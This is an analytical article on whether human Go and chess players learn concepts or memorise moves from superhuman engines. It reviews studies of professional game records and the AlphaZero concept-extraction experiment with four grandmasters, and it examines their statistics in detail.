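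Researchers can also test whether the expert can teach the idea. The expert explains it to a colleague who has never seen the AI's analysis, and the researcher tests the colleague on new cases. If the colleague improves more than someone who had an equally long lesson on another subject, the explanation probably contained something general. This test is close to the definition of a concept in the AlphaZero study. Marta and Dev would probably fail it, because Marta could teach only one move and Dev could only recommend using an engine.

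The result depends on what the teacher may use. If Marta had stored 50 positions and showed them all to a talented colleague, the colleague might find the principle she had missed. Schut and colleagues taught with examples, without explanations. A stricter version would allow the teacher only words, or only examples of their own. But an expert with tacit knowledge could fail that version, so failing it is weak evidence that the expert hasn't learned the idea.

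### Separating the concept from general practice

Players might improve even on well-chosen new cases because of practice in general, since most would benefit from working through dozens of difficult positions with excellent solutions. To control for this, a second group can follow a control curriculum of equally good AI material that does not teach the concept being tested.

Schut and colleagues did this with a neural network as the student. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than one in five test positions. They trained it either on concept prototypes, which are positions whose best plan exemplifies the concept, or on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which they used instead of human games so that both sets would be of equally high quality. They then tested both versions of the student on new positions of both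 kinds. Training on prototypes improved play on new prototypes faster than training on random positions did, but they did not run this comparison with the four grandmasters in their study.

With people, the same design gives four gains, each of them a score after teaching minus a score before it. Target cases are new cases that call for the concept, and other cases are new cases that don't. The formula is:

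concept-specific gain = (gain on target cases − gain on other cases) in the taught group − (gain on target cases − gain on other cases) in the control group.

An invented example shows how it works:

| Group | Target cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the concept | 30% to 55%, a gain of 25 points | 30% to 40%, a gain of 10 points |
| Control curriculum | 30% to 42%, a gain of 12 points | 30% to 40%, a gain of 10 points |

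The concept-specific gain is (25 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 13 points. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put that gain at 25 points.

The other cases matter when one group works harder than the other. In this example, subtracting the control group's 12-point gain on target cases from the taught group's 25 would also give 13, because both groups gained 10 points on the other cases. If the taught group had worked harder and gained 16 points on the other cases, the difference on target cases would still be 13, but the formula would give (25 − 16) − (12 − 10), or 7.

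The formula can also understate a concept's benefit. In Schut and colleagues' experiment, the student that trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the student that trained on random positions. If the same happened with people, the formula would subtract part of the concept's benefit. Researchers should therefore report all four gains as well as the final figure. They should also match the starting scores, since ten points are harder to gain from 85% than from 30%. Even then, if the target cases all share a memorable group of pieces, Marta could show a concept-specific gain too.

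Chance is another difficulty, because the result combines eight percentages, each with its own error. If each percentage in the example came from 100 independent answers, the standard error of the result (the typical size of its chance error) would be about 13 points, which is as large as the effect. Halving the standard error would take four times as many answers.

### When there are only a few experts

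Schut and colleagues' grandmasters each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in the whole study, and there are few players of their strength to recruit, so the obvious way to get more data is to collect more answers from each expert. Those answers should cover many different positions because, as Trattner points out, repeated ratings cannot fully make up for a shortage of distinct items. Researchers should also rotate the positions, so that the ones one expert sees before teaching are the ones another sees afterwards. Otherwise, experts might improve after teaching only because the second set was easier.

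Researchers can also use each expert as their own control by teaching several concepts at different times, which psychologists call a multiple-baseline design. Suppose an expert is to learn concepts A, B and C. Every session tests all three on new positions. The expert studies A after the second session, B after the fourth and C after the sixth. If the lessons work, the score for each concept should stay level until the expert studies it, so A should rise in the third session, B in the fifth and C in the seventh.

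If all three scores rise after the lesson on A, the expert has probably learned something more general, such as looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their teaching may have primed the grandmasters this way, although they think players at that level are less susceptible. They also gave each grandmaster a different set of concepts, so a good result could reflect either a quick learner or an easy concept. If all the experts learned the same concepts in different orders, researchers could begin to separate these two explanations.

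Randomizing the order of the lessons lets researchers calculate the probability of getting the result by chance. Three concepts can be taught in six orders. If the lessons had no effect, the order actually used would fit an expert's scores better than the other five only one time in six. With four experts and a separately drawn order for each, this would happen for all four only once in 6⁴, or 1,296, times. Four experts can therefore provide strong evidence that the lessons worked, if all four clearly show the pattern.

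The design has limits. If A and B overlap, a lesson on A will raise both scores and look like general improvement. Experts may tire of solving hard positions over repeated sessions, or learn from the tests themselves. If a score doesn't rise, the expert may still have learned something, because a test with few positions would often miss a modest gain.

A clear result from four grandmasters shows that people at that level can learn a concept from the AI, but it gives only a rough idea of how many others could. Researchers could run the full design, with a control curriculum, on several hundred strong amateurs, but a principle that is new to amateurs may be one that grandmasters have known for decades.

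## What do the games of professional Go and chess players show?

Game records contain millions of decisions by professionals who were trying to win, so they provide much larger samples than studies of a few experts. Tournament rules forbid players to consult an engine during a game. But nobody recorded what the players had studied beforehand, so researchers have to infer from the moves whether a player had learned a concept or was imitating an AI.

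The ban largely rules out deference at the board, where a player like Dev copies moves from a screen. In one exception, in September 2020, a 13-year-old professional Go player secretly used an engine in an online tournament game and later confessed. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compares her first 50 moves in that game with those in her 51 other professional games. Her moves lost an average of 1.02 percentage points of win rate against the engine's choice, compared with 2.35 in the other games. Her median loss fell only from 0.75 to 0.60, so most of the difference came from avoiding big mistakes. Cheating like this became easier when the pandemic moved tournaments online, but professional Go had improved well before then.

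### A jump after 66 flat years

Shin and colleagues graded more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. A move's score is 100 minus the win rate it gives up compared with KataGo's choice. They controlled for differences between players so that changes in who was playing would not be mistaken for changes in move quality. Quality rose comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then steeply.

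They also measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in their database, and subtracted its number from 60. A game whose first new move is move 10 therefore scores 50. This score tended to fall over the decades, since a growing stock of past games makes it harder to play a new sequence, but it rose sharply once superhuman engines arrived.

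A regression connects the two measures. With *A* equal to 1 for moves played after the arrival of superhuman AI and *N* equal to 1 for the novel move in each game, the estimate is

quality = 0.598 × *A* − 0.608 × *N* + 0.515 × *A* × *N*,

plus adjustments for the player and the move number. The table gives the resulting scores, in percentage points, relative to an ordinary move before AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
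|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.598 |
| Novel move | −0.608 | +0.505 |

Before AI, when professionals departed from known play, their moves were about 0.61 points worse than ordinary moves. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.09 points.

Each game has only one novel move under this definition. If a game has 59 ordinary moves that each improve by 0.598 points and one novel move that improves by 1.113, the novel move accounts for about 3% of the total gain. The ordinary moves include every move after the novel one, so many of them were also played in positions that no one had reached before. The regression shows that professionals became much better at departing from precedent, but it can't show whether they worked out the novel move during the game or found it earlier with an engine and remembered it.

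### Did access to engines cause the gain?

The timing suggests that engines caused the jump, and a second research group found the same jump using a different engine. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used Leela Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaGo's successor, to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019 (749,190 moves). Before February 2017, when the first superhuman Go program became publicly available, professionals' moves lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win rate compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. The number of moves that lost ten points or more fell by about a third.

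To test whether players had improved simply because they had a new practice partner, Choi and colleagues looked at Crazy Stone, a program released in 2015 that was far weaker than professionals. They found no improvement after its release. This counts against the idea that any additional computer practice was enough, although professionals may have had little interest in practising against a program they could easily beat.

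Military service in South Korea provides a better comparison. Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and Go professionals on duty have little time to study and no powerful computer. Shin and colleagues studied 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals. They compared players who were serving when open-source engines arrived in October 2017, and so lacked access for at least six months, with players who were not. After the engines arrived, the players with access reduced their average loss per move by 0.278 points more than the soldiers did, with a standard error of 0.094. The soldiers' play did not change significantly. Shin and colleagues also published a peer-reviewed paper on these games, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

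Military life might have hurt the soldiers' Go even without engines. To check, Shin and colleagues compared players who served in 2015 with players who didn't, using only games from before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. The difference was 0.081 points with a standard error of 0.090, which is indistinguishable from zero. Engines therefore probably caused the later gap, but the comparison doesn't show how the knowledge reached the players. A soldier in 2015 missed little by being away from his colleagues because opening play was changing slowly, but by 2018 he was missing both the engines and the conversations among players who had been using them.

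The comparison also can't show whether players memorised moves or learned concepts, since a soldier without an engine has no chance to do either. Between AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and the release of open-source engines in October 2017, professionals could study AlphaGo's moves but not its evaluations. The difference between players with access and soldiers in that period was only 0.076 points, well within chance. The large gain came once software displayed several candidate moves, a win rate for each, and the continuation the engine predicted. Shin and colleagues conclude from this timing that people learn from an AI's "reasoning processes" rather than from its actions.

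The dates do not fully support this conclusion. DeepMind had released only 50 of AlphaGo's games against itself, so players had little to understand or memorise. An open-source engine can evaluate any position, which gives players far more to understand but also far more to memorise. The win rates it provides also don't explain why a move is good or bad. In an interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, said that engines had made players' joint reviews of their games "almost meaningless", because the win rate after each move now identifies the mistakes. Players can learn from the win rates which moves are mistakes, and may or may not go on to find out why.

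### Good moves that KataGo would not have played

Shin and colleagues checked for memorisation in several ways in their 2023 paper. In the most direct check, they examined only the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice. These moves improved too, by a similar amount and at the same time, which looks like evidence against memorisation.

One problem is that a memorised move may not be KataGo's top move. Professionals have studied with several engines, including Leela Zero and Handol, a Korean program. A player who has memorised Leela Zero's top move will count as disagreeing with KataGo whenever the two engines differ, and will usually receive a high score. So will a player who memorised an engine's second suggestion because it suited his style.

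Removing the matching moves can also bias the average score of the moves that remain. Suppose, with invented figures, that players match KataGo in 40 positions out of 100, make small errors that score 98 in another 30, and make larger errors that score 94 in the last 30. The 60 moves that don't match average 96. The players then memorise KataGo's move in 20 of the positions where they made larger errors, so those 20 moves now match and are removed. The remaining 30 small errors and 10 larger ones average 97, although the players handle those positions no better than before. If they had memorised KataGo's moves in positions where they made small errors, the average would have fallen. Players have most to gain from studying their large errors, so an upward bias seems more likely.

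Choi and colleagues found that professionals matched the engine's first choice more often after 2017, and that players under about 27 gained the most. The younger players' match rate rose by 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did for the engine's first choice, 2.5 points more for its top three moves and 1.8 points more for its top five. Choi and colleagues infer that players tend to learn the best move rather than those close to it. Memorising first choices would produce this pattern, whereas a player who had learned to judge positions better might be expected to choose more good moves of every rank. But players were already choosing a top-five move more often than the first choice, so there was less room to improve on the top-three and top-five rates.

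### New boards with familiar corners

Shin and colleagues also looked later in the game and found that move quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20. More than half of novel moves come before move 10, and 99% of games are unique by move 21. A player at move 25 is therefore almost always looking at a board he has never seen, and nobody can memorise the best move for every possible board.

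This rules out memorised whole-board positions as the source of the later gains, but the gains could still come from memorised corner sequences. Players begin by contesting the four corners, often with standard sequences called joseki that have been developed over centuries. If each corner takes eight moves, the four together take 32, so a player can still be playing from memory well after move 20. A player who has memorised ten sequences for each corner can combine them into 10,000 different arrangements, so a new whole-board position is almost inevitable even if the player has no new ideas.

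*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much professional Go players changed their corner play. The study examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where a fight began. The four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total in the years before engines, and as much as 37% after 2017. The most common pattern of the AI period had almost never appeared before, and its share soon reached 18.7%.

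They also calculated a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns. It rose from about 0.005, the value for 200 equally common patterns, to about 0.05, the value for 20. Professionals were departing from their predecessors' play earlier in the game, as Shin and colleagues found, but a great many of them were adopting the same patterns.

Memorisation would easily explain why professionals converge on the same few patterns, but so would a shared principle that usually recommended those patterns. In 2021, the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues prefer the second kind of explanation for the strongest players, suggesting that they adopt the engines' patterns more readily because they can work out why the patterns are good and how to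 continue from them. This is plausible, but the strongest players may also have spent the most time memorising patterns, which would produce the same counts.

Players also spent less time than before on standard patterns and more time later in the game. Quick play suggests recall, though people also play quickly in positions they understand well. Some of the improvement after the corners may come from having longer to think, which affects how to interpret the other evidence.

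Beheim (2025) found a smaller change. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, he analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and described AI's effect on opening moves as a "modest, short-lived disruption". His measures use the first two moves, when players usually just occupy corners. Choi and colleagues followed eight moves within one corner, where engines overturned established judgements about who comes out ahead. Both findings can be right, since players may open much as they did before and then handle the corners differently.

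Beheim also gives an example of Go professionals following an authority long before they had engines. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move in a popular opening. The move had a respectable win record, but it disappeared from professional play soon afterwards. Players who dropped it because of his verdict were deferring to a person, much as some now defer to an engine when they choose what to study.

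### What happens when the opponent deviates

Replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's choices improved after the arrival of AI as well, as Shin and colleagues found.

The first deviation usually comes very early, which is a problem for the method. Professionals match KataGo on about 40% of their moves. If every move had an independent 40% chance of matching, only about one game in 39 would match KataGo through the first four moves. Professionals probably match more often than that at the start of a game, but in many games the first deviation must still come when only a few stones are on the board. In the example Shin and colleagues use to explain the method, it is the third move.

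An opponent who deviates at move 3 has probably played a normal opening move that KataGo ranks slightly lower. A professional will have seen that move hundreds of times and could easily have memorised an engine's reply. So the check catches only players who have learned a single best sequence and none of the alternatives, and no serious professional studies that way. Counting only rare, strong deviations after, say, move 15 would be a better test.

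### Adding the engine's own games

Shin and colleagues also tested whether the rise in novelty came from players copying new moves that engines had played first. Such moves would have counted as novel because the database contained only human games. They generated 600,000 moves of an AI playing itself, added them to the records as though they dated from just before superhuman AI arrived, and recalculated which moves were novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed. It also remained when they counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice.

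At 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves make about 10,000 games, a small sample of what professionals could have seen in their own studies. An engine that plays itself also mostly follows the lines it rates best for both sides. Professionals also prepare for human opponents who play other moves, so they study positions that rarely come up in self-play. A line that a player found at home and memorised could easily be missing from the 600,000 moves. And since novelty depends on the whole board, a player who combines familiar corner positions in a new way will still score as original.

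Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation "cannot be the sole explanation" for the improvement. Their checks support this for the simplest form of memorisation, in which players recite a sequence from the first move and stop improving when it ends. The support is much weaker if professionals have memorised hundreds of corner sequences from several engines, along with the usual replies to each. Even then, they must choose sequences that suit the stones elsewhere on the board, and the corners increasingly affect one another in moves 21 to 50. Professionals therefore probably learned something about choosing between patterns as well as the patterns themselves, but the published checks don't isolate what they learned about choosing. A sharper test would exclude every move that continues a known corner sequence or is among the top few choices of any popular engine, then compare play in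 the same kinds of position before and after AI.

### Most of the gain comes before move 50

The most informative result about concepts may be where in the game the improvement stops. In their study of Korean professionals, Shin and colleagues plotted the average loss per move across a game, which typically lasts a little over 200 moves. The loss is small in the opening, largest in the middle of the game, when the players fight over groups of stones, and small again near the end, when few sensible moves remain. After open-source engines were released, the average loss fell for moves 1 to 50 but stayed the same for moves 51 to 140.

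Choi and colleagues found the same decline when comparing younger and older players. In the first 30 moves, players under 27 improved by 0.203 points per move more than older players did. Averaged over the first 180 moves, the difference was only 0.050. Since each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves and 90 of the first 180, the advantage after move 30 works out to roughly 0.02 points per move, about a tenth of the advantage in the opening. Both groups had access to engines, so these figures understate how much younger players gained, but there is no reason to think they understate it more late in the game than early.

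Professionals had plenty of room to improve in the middle game, where their losses were largest. If they had learned principles that apply across the whole game, such as a better sense of which groups are weak, their middle-game moves should have improved. Memorisation explains the lack of improvement well, because corner sequences have ended by then and no two middle games are alike. Shin and colleagues similarly suggest that the positions may be too complex and too varied for players to discover new principles in them.

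The result is still consistent with players having learned real but narrower concepts. For example, a principle about when to invade a corner early would help in hundreds of different openings but not after move 50. Middle-game fighting also depends heavily on calculating long sequences, and players can't acquire an engine's ability to search. The Go records therefore fit a mixture of memorised patterns and opening principles. They give little support to the idea that professionals became better at judging positions in general.

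### Chess players improved more gradually

Chess players had computers to practise with decades before Go players did. Choi and colleagues describe a study by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, *Training with AI* (2023), which used the fact that chess computers were available in Western Europe from 1977 but in the Soviet Union only from 1989. Players with access improved more, but the benefit went to those weaker than the machines. Gaessler and Piezunka think the computers helped mainly as practice partners for people who lacked human ones. Players can improve this way by playing more games against a good opponent, without memorising engine moves or learning new concepts.

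In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) selected the top 20 players in the world, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65 for each year from 1985 to 2021. They compared more than 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents with the choices of Stockfish 16, which is rated about 700 points above the best human. They left out fast games, moves after move 60, and the first ten moves of every game, because players at this level know the openings so well.

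The chess results exclude the first ten moves, so they are more relevant to general skill than the results of the Go studies, which concentrate on the opening. Some memorised play remains, since elite players often prepare lines well beyond move 10.

The accuracy of the world's top 20 chess players improved steadily, with no sudden jump. It had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine, but anything that grew steadily over those years, such as access to databases and the internet, would also correlate with accuracy. Juniors' accuracy did jump around 1999, when powerful home computers, strong engines and online game collections all became common. Bilalić and colleagues regard their evidence that AI caused these gains as largely circumstantial and would like a natural experiment such as the one with Korean soldiers.

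Estimates of the gain also depend heavily on which players researchers study. Bilalić and colleagues report that the top 20 players increased their share of best moves by around two percentage points between the mid-1990s and 2010. In an earlier study of only world champions and their opponents, Anthony Strittmatter and colleagues estimated an increase of more than eight percentage points over the same period.

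The quality of elite chess play showed no clear improvement after engines of AlphaZero's type became available to players in the late 2010s. It fell in 2020 and 2021, the last two years of the data, possibly because faster games had become more common and players were competing from home during the pandemic. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his "hero" in 2019 and said it had made him a very different player in style. He went unbeaten for 125 games between July 2018 and October 2020. But the measured quality of his play had peaked around 2012 and 2013, and in 2018 and 2019 it came close to that level without reaching it.

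The history of the engines probably explains much of why Go players improved suddenly and chess players did not. The best chess engines had overtaken the best humans by the mid-2000s, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new technology added less than 30 rating points to an already enormous lead. In Go, the best programs went from amateur level to far beyond the world champion within about two years. Go players therefore received many corrections to their play at once, while chess players had been absorbing theirs for well over a decade.

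Some chess players may have learned a concept from AlphaZero even though the line for chess is flat. Suppose a player learns an idea that applies to one move in 50 and saves two points of win rate each time. His average improves by 0.04 points per move, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. An idea can also help a player win games without improving his score at all, if it leads to positions that Stockfish rates as equal but human opponents find hard to play. Carlsen's own account of his change in style would fit this, but his style could also have changed without any gain in measured quality if AlphaZero inspired him without teaching him much. Career averages are too coarse to distinguish these possibilities, which is a good reason to teach selected concepts to grandmasters and test for each one.

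### Chess960 as a test without memorised openings

Records of Chess960 games can help show what professionals have learned from engines. In Chess960, organisers normally draw one of 960 possible arrangements of the back row shortly before play. If engines have mainly taught professionals opening lines, their first moves should have improved only in ordinary chess, whereas principles about developing pieces or using space should have improved their first moves in Chess960 as well.

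The best way to use the variant is to follow the same players in both games. A researcher would grade their first 15 moves with the same engine before and after a change in what they could study, such as the arrival of neural-network engines. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average loss per move shrinks by 1.0 point in ordinary chess and by 0.3 points in Chess960. The 0.3-point improvement in Chess960 can't come from lines that begin at the usual starting position. The additional 0.7-point improvement in ordinary chess depends in some way on that position, and memorised lines are the most obvious explanation.

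Several things could distort the comparison. Professionals may have played more Chess960 in recent years and improved through practice, so the researcher should also compare players with similar experience of the variant. The two kinds of game need similar time limits, because players make more mistakes when they have less time. After a dozen moves, many Chess960 games reach pawn structures that also occur in ordinary chess, so memorised patterns become useful again. The first few moves therefore provide the clearest evidence, although strong players make the fewest serious errors in them.

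A gain in Chess960 would be stronger evidence that players had learned a concept than the lack of a gain would be that they hadn't, because some principles hold only when the pieces start on their usual squares. For example, a player may have learned from an engine when to push the pawn in front of a castled king's rook, and understand why it works. In a shuffled position, the bishops and queen that make the attack succeed may stand elsewhere, so he would show no gain at the start of a Chess960 game despite having learned a concept.

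## Did chess grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero?

Game records can't show whether a player has learned a particular concept from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues therefore extracted concepts from the program, taught some of them to four grandmasters, and tested the players on new positions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its analysis. The gain is probably real, but the players may have learned these concepts or only a general habit of looking for moves that seem unnatural.

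### A retreat in the middle of an attack

In one example position, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would play Rxh5, capturing with a rook on the king's side of the board. But AlphaZero plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first row and starting to shift the pieces to the other side.

Schut and colleagues report that this plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage, although it looks wrong because it relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to reorganise. They wanted to know whether something inside AlphaZero's network distinguished this plan from the alternatives, and whether the same thing distinguished AlphaZero's plans in other positions.

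### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero's search produces a tree of possible continuations from a position. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with others in the same tree that it had rated lower or explored less. They left out pairs in which the two continuations were about equally good, since AlphaZero's choice between them could have been arbitrary.

Each layer of the network turns a board position into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for a second list of the same length, the concept vector **v**. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry in **v** and adding the results gives the position a score for the concept. The vector has to give AlphaZero's continuation at least as high a score as the rejected one at every step. Among the vectors that do this, the method picks the one with the smallest entries overall:

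minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **z**⁺(*t*) ≥ **v** · **z**⁻(*t*) for every step *t* up to *T*.

Here **z**⁺(*t*) is the list of activations after *t* steps of AlphaZero's continuation, **z**⁻(*t*) is the list after *t* steps of the rejected one, and *T* is the number of steps compared. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of **v**. The researchers require that a concept contain no irrelevant detail, so they keep this sum small, which pushes most entries to zero so that most activations don't affect the score. A vector of all zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so in practice the first score has to exceed the second by a fixed margin.

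An invented example with only three activations per position shows how this works.

| | AlphaZero's continuation | Rejected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 3, 4) |
| Step 2 | (1, 6, 3) | (4, 4, 2) |

Only the second number is higher in AlphaZero's continuation at both steps. With a required margin of 1, the solution is **v** = (0, 0.5, 0). It gives scores of 2.5 against 1.5 at the first step and 3 against 2 at the second.

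One of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 activations, so many vectors could satisfy a few inequalities by accident. They reduced this risk by adding more rejected continuations, including some that follow AlphaZero's plan for a move or two before departing from it. The extra comparisons also make a single vector less likely to mix unrelated ideas. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece.

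They also checked the general approach on concepts that people already have. They knew which positions contained these concepts, and they reported that the method found good vectors from little data. Nobody could label positions this way for new concepts, so they relied on AlphaZero's preferences between continuations.

### Where they looked

Schut and colleagues focused on ideas that AlphaZero acquired late in training. They selected positions from its games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.

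They also had to choose which layers of the network to examine. They fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, then counted how many independent directions the activations spanned in each layer, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The board positions themselves spanned almost the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters, so greater variety in the positions probably didn't cause the gap. The researchers searched for new concepts in those two layers.

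Late layers are a sensible place to look for unfamiliar ideas. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* found that the early layers of a different chess network encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in late layers. That network plays without search, so the result may not apply to AlphaZero.

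### Discarding most of the candidates

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues first collected prototypes for each vector, then tested whether a weaker network could learn from those prototypes. A prototype is a further position in which the vector scores AlphaZero's preferred continuation higher than a rejected one at every step.

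The researchers trained this student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, to reproduce the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. After 50 passes through a small training set, the student played the test positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which the researchers attribute to their rule that student and teacher must agree on fewer than a fifth of the positions.

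The next filter compared AlphaZero's games with human games. From each set of games, the researchers calculated a list of basic directions in the network's activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector by combining *k* directions from one list:

novelty score = error using *k* directions from human games − error using *k* directions from AlphaZero's games.

To use invented figures, if the best combination of human directions leaves an error of 0.30 and the best combination of AlphaZero's leaves 0.25, the score is 0.05. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the vector better than human games do, but it doesn't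 show that no player knew the idea.

### The lessons and the test

Schut and colleagues call the human part of their work preliminary. They recruited four grandmasters, all former or current world champions. The blogger jk_182 names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess. The published results don't show which player got which score.

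Three of the players worked on three concepts each and the fourth worked on four, with no concept shared between players. The study had three phases:

1. Each player solved four puzzles per concept, which gave a baseline.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player solved a new set of puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last sets. They did not tell the players which puzzles shared a concept or describe the concepts to them. The players wrote a summary of their thinking at each stage. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

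| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| Second | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| Third | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 |

The 7/15 in the last row is probably a misprint for 7/16. Four concepts with four puzzles each should make 16 puzzles, and 7/16 better fits the 6-point gain that Schut and colleagues report.

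Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept.

### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's analysis and 24 of 51 afterwards, a rise from 25% to 47%. A standard comparison of two proportions gives

*z* = (0.471 − 0.250) / √(0.359 × 0.641 × (1/52 + 1/51)) ≈ 2.3,

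where 0.359 is the share of puzzles solved across both phases. If the study period had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Using 7/16 for the fourth player makes little difference.

This calculation pools all the puzzles, although answers from the same player are related. Comparing each player only with their own baseline gives almost the same *z*. The result is reasonably good evidence that these four players did better in the last phase, because the random draw should have kept either set from being systematically easier.

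How other grandmasters would do is less certain. If each player counts as a single observation, the average gain is about 22 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, and the probability of a result this extreme by chance is close to 5%. That probability is 4.5% if the fourth player's final score was 7/15 and 5.8% if it was 7/16, so whether the result passes the conventional 5% threshold depends on how the misprint is resolved. The first player also contributed 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. The other three together rose from 13/40 to 19/39, which gives a *z* of only about 1.5.

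The results by concept are less conclusive. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would move in the same direction about 11% of the time, according to a sign test. This test ignores the size of each change, so it can easily miss a real effect.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But with the rest of their results, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The total gain was 11 puzzles across 13 concepts. Scores on two concepts fell by at least one puzzle each, so scores on the eight that rose must have gained at least 13 puzzles between them. The spread is smallest if five of the eight rose by two puzzles and three by one, which gives a standard deviation of 1.14 and a standard error of 1.14 / √13,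 or about 0.32. The article gives no formula for the 0.12, so that figure may measure something else. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain is still about 2.7 standard errors above zero, in line with the pooled result.

### What memory and deference can explain

The players had no AlphaZero analysis of the final puzzles, so they couldn't copy its answers. The puzzles were also new, so memorised answers don't explain much of the players' performance. A player like Marta, who remembers a retreat in one position without knowing its purpose, would have got little help on them from the continuations she had just studied.

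A player could have improved a little without learning a concept if the teaching and test puzzles contained similar pawn structures or groups of pieces. Anyone can check this, because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used with the grandmasters. But shared patterns could explain the whole gain only if they appeared often in the 12 to 16 test puzzles and required the same move each time. The players more likely learned something they could apply to new positions.

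### Did the players learn concepts or what kind of move to expect?

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. Players primed in this way would do better on the final puzzles even if they had learned none of the individual concepts.

A small change in habits would be enough to produce a rise close to the 22 percentage points that the four players gained together. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 40% of the puzzles a player at first considers AlphaZero's move but rejects it because another move looks more natural. After seeing a dozen solutions, the player chooses AlphaZero's move in half of those cases and otherwise plays as before. The player's score rises by 20 percentage points.

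The way the players studied makes this explanation more plausible. To learn one of the concepts, a player had to work out what four puzzles had in common without knowing which four belonged together. But the player could use all 12 or 16 puzzles to learn the general lesson that AlphaZero often prefers an unnatural move.

The researchers' experiments with networks don't show whether the grandmasters learned the concepts. The networks learned more from prototypes than from a control curriculum of general practice, but no grandmaster studied a control curriculum. A network also goes through its training positions many times and adjusts its parameters on each pass, while a grandmaster learns from a few examples.

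The results by concept can't separate the two explanations either. The table compares the observed changes with the average results expected if studying AlphaZero's continuations had no effect or helped equally on every concept. For simplicity, all players and puzzles are treated as alike. The chance of solving a puzzle is 36% in both phases if there is no effect, and rises from 25% to 47% if the benefit is equal.

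| | Concepts up | Level | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with no effect | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Expected with an equal benefit for every concept | 8.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Observed | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The observed pattern is almost exactly what we would expect if the benefit were equal across concepts. Schut and colleagues take the eight improvements as a sign that people could learn most of the concepts. But priming should help with every concept, so it would produce the same pattern, as would real concept learning if the concepts were about equally easy to learn. With four puzzles per concept in each phase, chance alone could explain the differences between concepts.

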